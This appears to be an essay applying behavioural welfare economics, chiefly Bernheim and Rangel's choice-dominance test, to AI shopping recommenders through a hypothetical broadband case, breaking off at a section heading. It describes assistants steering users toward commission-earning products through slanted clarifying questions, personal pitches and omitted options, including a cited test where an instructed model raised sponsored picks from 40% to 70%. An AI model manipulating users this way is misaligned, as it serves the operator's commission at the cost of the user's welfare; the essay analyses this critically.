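# Whether choices that hold across all frames reveal user welfare under AI recommendation

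## Choice, framing and what a recommender controls

Revealed preference is the inference from what a person chooses to what that person prefers. Economists use it to judge whether a price, a tax or a policy leaves people better off, because they can observe purchases but not preferences. The inference becomes unreliable when people choose differently from the same options because the presentation has changed. Behavioural welfare economics studies what is good for people whose choices vary in this way. One of its approaches is to rely only on choices that hold under every presentation. If a person never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented, this approach treats x as better for that person.

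A recommender is any AI system that selects, orders or describes options for a user, such as a ranked feed or a conversational shopping assistant. Because the recommender arranges how the options are presented, the fact that users follow its advice may not show that the advice was good.

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) starts from the standard definition, in which x is strictly revealed preferred to y if the person chooses x, and not y, from the set {x, y}. For example, if a café sells tea and coffee at the same price and a customer buys tea, an economist records that tea is revealed preferred to coffee.

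That note is of little use unless it holds on other days, so the theory adds a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, if someone picks X when Y is available, that person must not pick Y and leave X from any set containing both. If the customer buys coffee from the same counter on Tuesday, the economist has to write "coffee over tea" under "tea over coffee", but the customer cannot strictly prefer each drink to the other. Someone who picks tea from {tea, coffee} and coffee from {tea, coffee, juice} also violates the condition, because both drinks were available each time.

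### Menus, frames and choice reversals

Something as ordinary as a new sign over the coffee machine may explain the Tuesday coffee. To represent such influences, Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write a choice problem as a pair (A, f). A is the menu, the set of options the person can choose from, and f is the frame, an observable feature of the situation that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot, the default option in an online shop, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. Bernheim and Rangel independently arrived at nearly the same notation, (X, d), and call d an "ancillary condition".

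If the café stops selling tea, the menu has changed, and a customer who switches to coffee contradicts nothing. Hanging up a sign changes only the frame. Some changes of circumstance alter neither the menu nor the frame. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of a person who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. This person wants different things in different weather, so the choices are not inconsistent.

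A choice reversal occurs when someone chooses x over y in one frame and y over x in another. Bernheim and Rangel prefer this term to the common "preference reversal". Their term is more accurate because only the choice has visibly reversed. Goldin and Reck show why a reversal makes it impossible to simply infer a person's preference from their choice. Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do when they must opt out. The default does not alter what any customer wants done with the data. If the company also assigned customers to the two policies at random, the groups are alike, so some customers would say yes under one policy and no under the other. Each of these customers has a single preference, so one of their two answers fails to match it, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

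Records often omit the frame. Someone who has the café's receipts but doesn't know how the counter looked sees a customer who takes tea on some days and coffee on others, and may well conclude that the customer is indifferent. They cannot tell from the receipts alone whether the customer is indifferent or follows the signs. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, without further assumptions, any pattern of varying choices can be explained by some account of the frames.

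### What a recommender controls

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calls the design of the situations in which people choose "choice architecture". Its report *Online Choice Architecture* (2022) sorts 21 online practices by whether they affect the structure of a choice (defaults, ranking), the information in it (framing, complex language) or the pressure on the chooser (scarcity claims, reminders). The CMA treats the term as neutral. For example, a default can keep a computer secure or enrol the user in an antivirus subscription they don't need.

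A conversational recommender can use most of these means and a few that a web page lacks. The most basic is selecting which options to present. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Of the answers that named a specific product, 2.07% were followed within a day by a visit to that product's page, against 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when a shopper opened any product page at the named shop, 44% of the time a page showed a product from the shopper's own answer. The share fell to 1.5% when a similar answer given to somebody else was used instead. The study is observational, and some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked. It covers visits, not purchases, and both authors work for a vendor, Scrunch AI.

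When an assistant leaves a product out of its answer, the shopper's menu usually stays the same, because the shopper can still go and buy the product. In Iannelli and Ai's study, shoppers kept browsing once they reached the shop, and they looked at more products that the assistant had not named than they did in ordinary weeks. In such cases the shortlist is a frame that works through limited attention. People choose the best of the options they notice, which may be fewer than those available. Salant and Rubinstein model this as a person who chooses the best of the first n options that come to mind. If an agent does the buying itself, and buys only from its own list, an omission does remove the option for as long as the user leaves the purchase to the agent.

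Order affects people who stop reading early. In a model that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, a person goes down a list and takes the first option that meets some threshold. Moving a different acceptable option to the top changes the choice, even though the person values every option the same. For defaults, Salant and Rubinstein add a bonus to whichever option is the default, so the person keeps it unless an alternative is better by more than the bonus. Goldin and Reck describe passive people who consider only the default, which produces the same behaviour. An observer who sees someone keep the default therefore can't tell whether that person compared the alternatives and found none good enough to justify switching, or never looked at them.

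A recommender also controls how products are described. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, which often shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference ("my pick would be ...") in 79%, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also labelled some product "best" in 73% of its answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. So the same question may bring a personal endorsement or a list of possibilities, depending on where the shopper asks it. The recommended products also varied. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only about 18% of their combined products, though inconsistent product names make that an underestimate.

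A summary can also change the tone of its source. In tests on product reviews and media interviews, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most models altered the framing in about 15% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. With Amazon reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral. Those models are several generations old, so these rates don't show how current assistants behave.

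The least visible way an assistant can influence a choice is through the question it asks first. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found clarifying questions in 82% of ChatGPT's product answers and more than 90% of the other assistants'. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a small synthetic test of slanted questions. In one case, the first of two pairs of headphones is better on one feature, the second is more comfortable, and they tie on battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about comfort answers "comfort". So does a user who cares far more about the first pair's strong feature but ranks comfort above battery life, because the question doesn't offer that feature as an option. A selector given only the answer picks the second pair for both users. On Li's utility scale, this is right for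 the user who cares most about comfort, for whom the second pair scores 0.801 and the first 0.530. It is wrong for the other user, for whom the second pair scores 0.525 and the first 0.760.

Across 40 cases, Li instructed a language model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit its rival's. The share of sponsored selections rose from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform benefits from one product but told the model to stay helpful, changed no selections. Li invented the users and their utilities, so the test can't show how often real shops do this. It does show that a recommendation can be wrong even when the user answers truthfully and the selector follows the answer faithfully.

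Selection and presentation also interact. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model an assistant that shortlists the two products with the highest true utility for each consumer. The consumer then chooses between them, giving too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. The shortlist includes the consumer's best option, and its price may have fallen. Some consumers still end up worse off than with no assistant, because they switch to a lower-quality product and save too little to make up for the lost quality.

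### What "serving the user" can mean

Calling those consumers badly served assumes some standard of welfare. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, sets out the main candidates. Welfare may consist in achieving a person's true objectives, which choices may or may not reveal. It may be well-being, which on some views researchers can measure directly. Or it may be defined by choice itself, regardless of what lies behind the choice. Serving a user can therefore mean satisfying their preferences, raising their well-being or respecting their choices. These can differ, and Salant and Rubinstein warn that equating what people choose with what makes them well off requires a strong assumption.

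### Three broadband plans

The rest of the argument uses a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI assistant to help pick a home broadband plan. Plan A is cheap and slow. Plan B is expensive and fast. Plan C is expensive, comes with extras such as a television package, and earns the assistant's operator a commission on each sale.

The case is plausible. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, and lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the risks. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that merchants paid it a fee to support the checkout feature. According to OpenAI, the fee did not affect which products appeared, although whether a merchant had enabled the feature was a factor when ChatGPT chose among sellers of the same product.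 OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes product results as separate from advertisements. Plan C could still be a good plan despite the commission. In 16 of Li's 40 cases, the sponsored product was the best one for the simulated user.

The assistant can present the plans in three ways. It leads with price in frame 1, leads with speed in frame 2, and makes a personal pitch for C in frame 3. The prices, speeds and contract terms stay the same, and for now the pitch includes no facts missing from the other two frames. Within each frame, the user's choices follow a fixed ranking of the plans, so the user takes the highest-ranked plan available.

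| Frame | User's order | From {A, B} | From {A, C} | From {B, C} | From {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: price first | A, B, C | A | A | B | A |
| 2: speed first | B, A, C | B | A | B | B |
| 3: pitch for C | C, A, B | A | C | C | C |

The user chooses from {A, B} in frame 3 when the assistant recommends C and C then turns out to be unavailable at the user's address.

Within any single row, the user satisfies the weak axiom. Someone who saw only frame 3 would conclude that the user is perfectly consistent and likes C best. Down the columns, however, the user's choice between every pair of plans reverses at least once. The user chooses B over A only when speed comes first, and chooses C over the other two only under the pitch. The table also contains more information than real data usually do, because researchers typically observe each person under only one frame, as Goldin and Reck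 point out. Here, the assistant picks that frame. If it made the pitch every time, its sales records would show one user after another choosing C.

The user hears the pitch and buys C, and the operator collects its commission. What, if anything, do the choices in the table show about whether recommending C serves this user?

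## How the dominance test ranks options

The broadband user chooses from four menus in each of three frames, and many of the twelve choices contradict one another. Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking one option above another only if no choice contradicts that ranking, and leaving every other pair unranked.

### Choice situations and counted choices

A choice situation (X, d) is a menu X presented in a frame d. For each situation, a "choice correspondence", written Ch(X, d), lists the options the person is willing to choose. The list usually has one option, but it has two if the person would take either. In the broadband example, Ch({A, B}, frame 1) is {A}, because the user takes the cheap plan, A, when price comes first.

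The list covers what the person would choose, including in situations nobody has observed. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to learn this from records, experiments or a model that predicts behaviour. With a recommender, the analyst will have to predict many of these choices, since each user has usually faced only one frame.

The analyst then decides which situations to accept as evidence about welfare. The choices in those situations are the counted choices. They may include everything the person would ever do, or the analyst may first remove situations that seem to mislead the chooser. How to justify a removal is a separate problem. The definitions work for any collection of counted situations that meets two conditions:

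- Every menu that one can form from a finite number of the options appears in at least one counted situation.
- The person chooses something in every counted situation. If the person can walk away, walking away has to be on the menu as an option.

### Dominance and a weaker relation

An option x dominates y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in a counted situation where x is also available. In symbols:

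x P* y if, for every counted (X, d) with x and y in X, y is not in Ch(X, d).

Option x can dominate y even if the person sometimes chooses a third option over both, but a single choice of y when x is available defeats the ranking. Ordinary revealed preference is much easier to establish than dominance, which depends on all the observations together. As Bouacida and Martin (2017) point out in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, revealed preference takes each observation separately, so one purchase of x when y was available already reveals a preference for x.

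Suppose the analyst counts frames 1 and 2 of the broadband example and leaves out the pitch. Plan C is on the menu in six of the eight counted situations, and the user never takes it, so A and B both dominate C. The test doesn't rank A against B, because the user takes A from {A, B} when price comes first and B when speed comes first. On this evidence, recommending C is a mistake, since the user could have had A or B instead. The evidence doesn't settle whether the assistant should have recommended A or B.

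Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker relation, R', to express "no worse than". They write x R' y if, whenever both are available in a counted situation, the person is willing to choose y only when also willing to choose x. A different user might accept either A or B when price comes first, but only A when speed comes first. For this user A R' B holds, because B is never acceptable without A. But A doesn't dominate B, because the user is willing to choose B when price comes first, even though A is available. If the person chooses exactly one option in every situation, as the original broadband user does, then x dominates y exactly when x R' y holds and y R' x does not.

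Salant and Rubinstein independently proposed a similar relation that uses only choices between two options. They place x above y if the person picks x from {x, y} in every frame. When the person always chooses exactly one option, this relation ranks every pair that P* ranks and sometimes more, because a ranking under P* must also hold in larger menus. If someone always picks x from {x, y} but once picks y from {x, y, z}, the pairwise test ranks x above y, while P* leaves them unranked.

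### Why dominance never runs in a circle

A welfare ranking that puts a above b, b above c and c above a is no use for choosing among them, because each option ranks below another. An adviser who followed the ranking could charge a small fee for each "improvement" and return the person to the original option with less money, which economists call a money pump.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces such a circle, however erratic the choices. Suppose it did, so that x₁ dominates x₂, x₂ dominates x₃, and so on up to xₙ, which dominates x₁. By the first condition, some counted situation offers a menu of exactly these n options. The person can't choose x₂ there because x₁ is available, can't choose x₃ because x₂ is available, and so on around the circle to x₁, which is ruled out because xₙ is available. That leaves nothing to choose, which contradicts the second condition.

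A similar argument covers chains that mix the two relations. If x₁ dominates x₂, the person won't choose x₂ from the big menu. If x₂ R' x₃ also holds, the person would choose x₃ only if they would also choose x₂, so they won't choose x₃ either. A circle of "no worse than" links that includes even one dominance link would therefore again leave nothing to choose.

P* can still fail to be transitive. In Bernheim and Rangel's example there are no frames at all, only a person with odd habits:

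| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

Here a dominates b, because the person takes a from both menus that contain a and b. Similarly, b dominates c, because the person takes b from {b, c} and a from the triple. Neither a nor c dominates the other, because the person takes c from {a, c} and a from the triple. Dominance is therefore not transitive, and an adviser who has established that a dominates b and b dominates c still has to compare a and c directly.

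Salant and Rubinstein's pairwise relation does cycle here, ranking a over b, b over c, and c over a. To get a well-behaved ranking from pairs, they have to assume more about how people choose, such as that a person applies one fixed ordering within each frame. The broadband user meets that assumption, and for this user the pairwise relation and P* agree.

P* avoids the circle only because the analyst knows what the person takes from {a, b, c}. Without that line in the table, the first condition would no longer hold and P* would contain the same circle. Real purchase records always have such gaps. Bouacida and Martin computed P* from ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 single-person households, and it was free of circles for 79% of them. The same problem should arise with a recommender's logs, unless the analyst can predict the missing choices.

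### The most discerning ranking that never overrules a choice

One could build many other relations from the same choices. Bernheim and Rangel defend P* with a theorem about relations that never overrule a choice. A relation overrules a choice if it ranks another option on the menu above the one the person chose in a counted situation. A relation that ranks nothing never overrules a choice, but it is useless. According to the theorem, P* is the most discerning relation that never overrules a choice, meaning that it contains every ranking that any other such relation contains.

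Suppose some other relation places x above y where P* doesn't. Since x doesn't dominate y, the person chose y with x available in at least one counted situation. The other relation overrules that choice.

A consumer adviser might want to add "A is better than B" to the broadband ranking because few households need the extra speed. That would overrule the user, who chose B when A was also available and speed came first. The adviser might instead want to drop "A is better than C". Bernheim objects to this kind of weakening too, because it ignores a pattern that none of the user's counted choices contradict.

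So P* is the only candidate for anyone who accepts that a welfare ranking must respect every unambiguous pattern and never overrule a counted choice. The theorem does not justify the second requirement, and Rubinstein and Salant (2012) reject it in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. They assume that some mental process distorts people's underlying preferences, and they construct a case in which the dominated option is better.

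### Dominance as agreement among frames

Under the definition of P*, the analyst must check every menu in every frame. Another of Bernheim and Rangel's theorems makes this much easier when every menu appears in every counted frame and, within each frame, the person chooses whatever maximises a utility function u_d. Then x dominates y exactly when u_d(x) is greater than u_d(y) in every frame.

Option x dominates option y exactly when x has the higher utility in every frame. If x has the higher utility in every frame, the person never takes y while x is available, so x dominates y. Conversely, if x dominates y, the person doesn't choose y from the menu {x, y} in any frame, so x must have the higher utility in each.

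Economists who study self-control already used a similar standard, the multi-self Pareto criterion. It treats one person as several selves and counts a change as an improvement only if every self prefers it. Under the theorem's two conditions, each frame corresponds to a self. Bernheim and Rangel stress that using the result doesn't require believing that the brain contains separate decision-makers, because P* is derived from choices alone.

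The broadband example meets both conditions, so dominance follows directly from the user's rankings. The user ranks both A and B above C in frames 1 and 2, but the order of A and B differs between the two frames.

The conditions can fail, though. No single ordering explains the choices of the person who chose among a, b and c. In the usual self-control problem, the selves are the same person at different dates. Nobody can decide today what to consume yesterday, so some menus never occur in some frames. A recommender could leave a similar gap by making the pitch for C only when C is in stock. The broadband example avoids this because it includes a choice from {A, B} in frame 3.

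### How strong framing leaves options unranked

How much P* can rank depends on how strongly the frames affect people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel show this with "coherent arbitrariness", a pattern that the psychologists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had studied. An arbitrary anchor, such as a number mentioned to a person, changes what the person chooses, but their choices are consistent as long as the anchor stays fixed.

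In the model, a person divides a budget between two goods, y and z, and acts as if maximising

U(y, z | d) = u(y) + d·v(z).

The functions u and v increase with the amount of each good, but at a decreasing rate. The anchor d can take any value from d_L to d_H, and a higher value makes the person want more z. By the agreement theorem, one bundle dominates another only if it gives higher U at every anchor. Since d enters as a simple multiplier, it is enough to compare the bundles at d_L and d_H.

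In an invented example, a user has £60 a month to divide between broadband speed and everything else, and u and v are both logarithms. The user spends the fraction d/(1 + d) of the budget on speed. If d is fixed at 1, that is £30, and £30 dominates every other amount. If different sales pages can move d between 0.8 and 1.25, the user may spend anything from about £27 to £33, and no amount in that range dominates another. If they can move d between 0.5 and 2, the unranked range is £20 to £40.

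Even then, P* ranks many options. Spending £40 dominates spending £45, because even the strongest anchor never makes the user want to spend more than £40. A plan also dominates a more expensive one with the same speed, because under every anchor the user prefers to have more money left for everything else. An assistant that recommends the more expensive of two otherwise identical plans therefore fails the test. The exception would be if some counted frame led the user to choose the more expensive plan when the cheaper one was available, but no anchor in this model does that.

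A more powerful kind of frame can eliminate the ranking entirely. In an example from Salant and Rubinstein, each option has a fixed weight, and the person picks the option with the highest product of weight and number of advertisements. Enough advertising can make the person choose any option, so P* is empty and the choices carry no information about which option is better. A limit on advertising would restore part of the ranking. If every option received at least one advertisement and at most k, x would dominate y when its weight was more than k times as large. With a limit of three, a plan's weight would have to be more than three times its rival's for the test to rank it higher.

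Rubinstein and Salant argue that a relation requiring agreement across frames typically leaves many pairs of options unranked, and that it ranks fewer as the analyst observes more of the person's behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the test can rank little when choices conflict severely. But they prove that its ranking approaches the ordinary revealed preference ranking as the conflicts shrink, so the test becomes less decisive only to the extent that framing affects choice.

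Bouacida and Martin's data on how much framing matters in practice are encouraging. Besides the grocery purchases, they used an experiment in which 102 students chose among payment plans from every possible menu. Among the people whose choices contained contradictions (53% of the students and all of the households), P* left an average of about 1.3 options per menu in both data sets, so it usually identified a single best option or came close. But neither setting resembles an assistant that can write a new pitch for every user, and the number of remaining options doesn't show that they are the right ones.

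### Why an accepted recommendation passes the test

Bernheim and Rangel call an option a "weak welfare optimum" in a menu if nothing else on that menu dominates it. Anything a person chooses in a counted situation is therefore a weak welfare optimum in the menu it came from, because another option could dominate it only if the person never chose it when both were available.

When the pitch (frame 3) is also counted, the user's choice of C from {A, B, C} removes both rankings that counted against C. The user rejected C at every opportunity in the other two frames, but the test doesn't weigh the number of choices on each side. It would give the same result if the user had rejected C in ninety-nine frames and accepted it in one. With all three frames counted, no plan dominates any other, and the recommendation of C passes.

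C is a weak optimum, which means only that the counted choices don't show any other plan on the menu to be better. A and B are weak optima too, so the operator can't cite the test as evidence that C is the best plan for the user.

An option can even be a weak optimum on a menu from which the person never chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel give an example loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, in which a shopper buys strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but walks away from a display of thirty. At the big display, walking away is a weak optimum because the shopper does it, and strawberry jam is also one because the shopper takes it over each alternative when the decision is simpler.

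The test can't assess the pitch itself either. The user chose A over C in the price-first frame and later chose C over A under the pitch, so neither outcome dominates the other. Bernheim and Rangel find, in their analysis of how much money would compensate a person for a change in circumstances, that the effect on welfare is always ambiguous if only the frame changes and both frames count.

Accepting a recommendation protects the chosen option only against other options on the menu at the time. Suppose A dominates C, but a buying agent that can purchase only B or C pitches C, and the user accepts. If that is the only counted choice made under the pitch, A still dominates C because A wasn't available, and the analyst can still say that the user would have been better off with A. If the assistant only leaves A out of its answer, A stays on the menu, and accepting C undoes A's dominance. The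 test therefore gives more protection to an assistant that hides the better plan than to one that removes it.

Bernheim and Rangel regard the protection of accepted options as a virtue and call it a "libertarian" principle. The test can't count any intervention as an improvement on a person's own counted choice. An official who thinks that people buy too much or too little speed can't present this opinion as a finding about their welfare. The official has to name the choices that should not count and say why. Bernheim and Rangel want this step to be explicit because they think that behavioural economists often discard inconvenient choices without adequate justification.

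Bernheim gives several reasons for deferring to choice. Choice may be the best available guide to well-being, even if it is imperfect. One can also argue, following John Stuart Mill, that people do better in societies that don't let those in power second-guess their choices. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that self-determination is a right, whatever its effect on well-being. Bernheim also argues that someone who consistently picks one option over another is very probably better off with it if nobody can reverse the choice "without misleading, confusing, or coercing him".

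These reasons are strongest when the threat to the chooser is a meddling official. In the broadband case, the party that wrote the pitch has an interest in the outcome. Deferring to the user's acceptance of C protects the user from a regulator, but it also protects the operator from criticism. The operator can try as many frames as it likes and needs the user to say yes in only one. Bernheim's lecture calls a frame an "exogenous" feature of the choice, but this only means that the chooser's own behaviour doesn't determine it, so a seller may still have picked it on purpose.

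The same problem arises for whole markets in a theorem by Bernheim and Rangel. They consider a competitive economy in which firms maximise profits at given prices and consumers may choose in any pattern. If every choice counts, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would give every consumer something that dominates what they have. As in the earlier argument, a bundle that dominates a consumer's purchase must have been beyond the consumer's budget. If the consumer could have afforded it, they passed it over for the purchase, so it can't dominate. The proof works for any frames, including ones that sellers have written to suit themselves.

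A sequence of offers can keep an option from being dominated even if it is worse in every respect. Bernheim describes how this can happen with people who foresee their own lapses. Suppose a user can take a refund of £10 or £8. Taking the £10 leads to a page of offers tomorrow, where the user knows they would swap the money for something they don't want today, so they take the £8. Because they chose the £8 when the £10 was available, the £10 doesn't dominate it. Bernheim replies that anyone who finds this absurd has already judged that the sequence of offers shouldn't count, and should say so openly.

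Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, study frames that buyers encounter only at the point of sale, and argue that the extra appeal these frames give a product is likely to be temporary. A broadband contract may run for a year or two, so the user lives with plan C long after the pitch has lost its effect. Yet accepting C at the point of sale is enough to make it a weak optimum.

An analyst therefore has to exclude frame 3, the pitch, to fault the recommendation of C on the menu {A, B, C}. Bernheim and Rangel allow this. They define a mistake as a choice that is made in a suspect situation and contradicted by the person's choices in other situations, and the purchase of C fits that definition once the pitch is excluded. But the analyst needs evidence about how the pitch worked on the user to treat it as suspect, because the user's choices are as consistent under the pitch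 as in the other two frames.

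## Deciding which differences are frames and which choices count

The case for excluding the pitch depends on frame 3 being a frame. A user who buys C after a warm recommendation could deny any inconsistency. The user turned down C in frames 1 and 2 but accepted C on good advice in frame 3, and C on good advice is arguably a different option from C alone. If so, the choices don't conflict and there is nothing to exclude. An analyst therefore has to decide which features belong to the options before deciding which choices to count.

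### Would the feature survive if someone else chose?

Bernheim and Rangel concede that one could treat almost any feature of a situation as part of the option. But if every feature is treated this way, so that "C, offered on a Tuesday under a blue banner" is a separate option, each option is available in exactly one situation and choices no longer provide any guidance for decisions.

One way to separate frames from features of the options is to imagine somebody else choosing on the person's behalf. Features that concern only the experience of having an option stay the same whoever chooses. An official who must give someone a red or a green car can sensibly ask which one the person would pick, because the colour doesn't depend on the chooser. Features that concern the act of choosing do change. Suppose a person picks x over y on the day itself, but y over x a day ahead. Relabelling the options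 as "x, chosen by me on the day" and "y, chosen by me a day ahead" removes the conflict, but an official can't deliver either one, because the official would be the one choosing. Anyone who wants to use the person's choices as a guide to choosing for them therefore has to treat the time of choice as a frame.

Suppose a relative orders the broadband while the user is at work. The household gets the same speed, price and television package as if the user had ordered it. Only the relative gets the assistant's enthusiastic pitch for C, so by this test the pitch is a frame.

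The argument establishes which line an adviser needs between frames and other differences, but not what people actually care about. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. In 2016, Bernheim recommended assuming that people care about the conditions under which they choose only insofar as those conditions affect what they choose. Recommendations make that assumption somewhat harder to defend.

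### Advice that carries information

In Bernheim and Rangel's definition, the menu depends on the information available to the person as well as on the objects. Suppose the user learns only from the pitch, and not from the other two frames, that C includes a sports channel they already pay £20 a month for elsewhere. A user who then switches from A to C has learned something about the plans, so the switch isn't a framing effect, and the later choice is the better guide to the user's welfare.

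The broadband example has ruled this out so far by giving all three frames the same facts. But even a bare "I'd take C" can be informative if the assistant knows something the user doesn't. If the assistant compared the plans with the user's past usage, its recommendation is evidence about C. If it recommends C to everyone because of the commission, the recommendation isn't evidence that C suits this user, and a user who takes it for expert opinion is making a factual mistake. The words are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from the transcript alone which one occurred.

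### Advice that makes refusal costly

A recommendation can also change a choice without changing what the person believes about the options. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who chooses between a safe and a risky action. Needless caution costs c₁, and a risk that goes wrong costs c₂. Without a recommendation, the person takes the risk if the probability of a bad outcome is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). Advice to play safe may change that probability, as information should. But it also adds a penalty Δ if the person ignores the advice and the risk goes wrong, which lowers the threshold to

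c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

The penalty may come from institutions. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from recommended practice can expect more scrutiny than one who harms a patient while following it. The penalty may also come from loss aversion, if people compare their results with what the advice would have given them and feel a shortfall more strongly than an equal gain. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, Δ equals (λ − 1)c₂.

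Suppose the broadband user isn't sure whether the household would miss the television package. Buying C needlessly lowers the user's payoff by 1, and so does buying A and missing the package. Without the pitch, the user buys A if the chance of missing the package is at most one half. If the pitch makes missing the package count double, Δ is 1 and the threshold falls to one third. A user who puts the chance at 40%, after taking into account any information in the recommendation, now buys C.

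Under the delegation test, this penalty is part of the frame, because the user would not have ignored anyone's advice if the relative had ordered A. McLaughlin and Spiess also leave the penalty out of what the algorithm's designer tries to minimise, though they mention a variant that includes it. Leaving it out is easy to accept in their main examples, where a judge or doctor bears the penalty for a decision about a defendant or patient. But the broadband user is choosing for themselves, so the unpleasant regret at having ignored advice is felt by the person whose welfare is in question.

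Even so, if we counted the discomfort as a feature of the plans, C would oddly look better next to the alternatives the more painful the assistant made it to refuse. The discomfort is a real harm of the pitch and a good reason to object to it, but it doesn't make C a better broadband plan.

### When choosing itself affects welfare

The delegation argument also assumes that an adviser who copies a person's choice gives that person what they wanted. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, study how this assumption can fail. In an example they take from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman splits money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty otherwise, though she would love someone to hand her the whole sum. None of her choices can reveal this, because if she could pass the decision to someone certain to favour her, she would feel responsible for that too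 and would split the money equally herself.

Suppose a person's choices maximise U(X, x), where x is an option and X is the menu it comes from. Adding any function W(X) to U leaves every choice unchanged, because W is the same for all the options on a menu. Choices therefore can't show how much better or worse off the person is for having faced a particular menu.

To measure what choices don't reveal, Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment that 2,800 people completed. They excluded 60, mostly for failed attention checks or technical errors. Participants divided small sums with a partner. In one game, they chose between $2 for each person and $4 for themselves with nothing for the partner. In other rounds, a computer imposed one of the same splits. Some participants could also take a payment and leave the game without their partner ever learning of it. Participants rated seven feelings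 about each outcome, including guilt, pride and financial satisfaction. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each feeling, then used those weights to put a dollar value on every outcome, including those the computer had imposed.

Participants valued the same split more when the computer imposed it than when they chose it themselves, by $1.03 on average for the less equal splits and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Judging by their own choices would therefore exaggerate how much they gain from being given the more equal split, by an average of $0.80 in a comparison that used everyone's ratings of both splits. It would also inflate the share of people who are better off with the more equal split, by 7% to just over 15% depending on the game. When participants knew which split the computer had passed over, the gap between imposed and chosen splits shrank to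 a statistically insignificant $0.17 for the more equal splits but was still $0.76 for the less equal ones.

These values rest on self-reported feelings and small stakes, and shortchanging a stranger probably causes more guilt than turning down a television package. But in the accompanying surveys, people reported that negative emotions lead them to avoid spending time on important decisions about money, health and careers. A broadband user may likewise accept C partly to end the conversation. The choice would then show that the user prefers C with no more discussion to A with more, which doesn't establish that they prefer C as a plan. Treating the conversation as a frame limits the analysis to the plans and ignores how the user felt while shopping.

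### Grounds for leaving choices out

If the pitch is a frame, the user's choices do conflict, and the analyst may want to leave some of them out. Doing so never removes a ranking from P* and often adds one, because a ranking needs only the absence of contrary choices. In the broadband example, the result depends entirely on which frames the analyst keeps:

| Frames counted | What P* ranks |
|---|---|
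| 1, 2 and 3 | Nothing |
| 1 and 2 | A and B above C |
| 1 and 3 | A above B |
| 2 and 3 | Nothing |
| 1 only | A, then B, then C |
| 2 only | B, then A, then C |
| 3 only | C, then A, then B |

If an operator persuaded the analyst to count only choices made under the pitch, the operator could cite P* as evidence that C is the best plan. The reasons for excluding a frame therefore matter more than the resulting ranking.

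Bernheim and Rangel are most confident about excluding a choice when the person misperceived the options. Suppose someone picks x when they hear both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark or the person is blind, the choice of x is the better guide to their welfare. Misperception would be a reason to exclude frame 3 if the user came away from the pitch with the wrong price for C, or believing that A was no longer on sale. Evidence of the misperception has to come from something other than the choices, such as a test of what the user remembers.

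Another ground is coherence, which means keeping the choices that fit together and dropping the anomalies. But a single choice is always coherent, so any behaviour is coherent if one looks at a small enough part of it. The broadband user is consistent within every frame, so coherence gives no reason to exclude the pitch in particular.

Trusting simple choices more would not help rank the three plans. People may understand a choice between two things better than a long list, but under the pitch the user takes C from {A, C} and from {B, C}, so keeping only the pairs leaves the plans as unranked as before. In other cases, using only pairs can bring back the circles that P* avoids. The pitch may also be the simpler frame, since "take C, you'll love it" is easier to follow than a table of prices.

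The analyst could instead follow the most common pattern and ignore the exceptions. The user rejects C in two of the three frames, so this would exclude the pitch. Bernheim and Rangel object that frames can't just be counted, because anyone can create more variations of the same frame. An operator with a language model could quickly write fifty versions of the pitch, which would outnumber the other two frames. Counting how often the user meets each frame has a similar problem, since an assistant that always makes the pitch turns it into the common pattern. A rare frame may also be the most helpful one. For example, the user might see the total cost of each contract only once, and choose well only then.

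### Why asking the user leads to a regress

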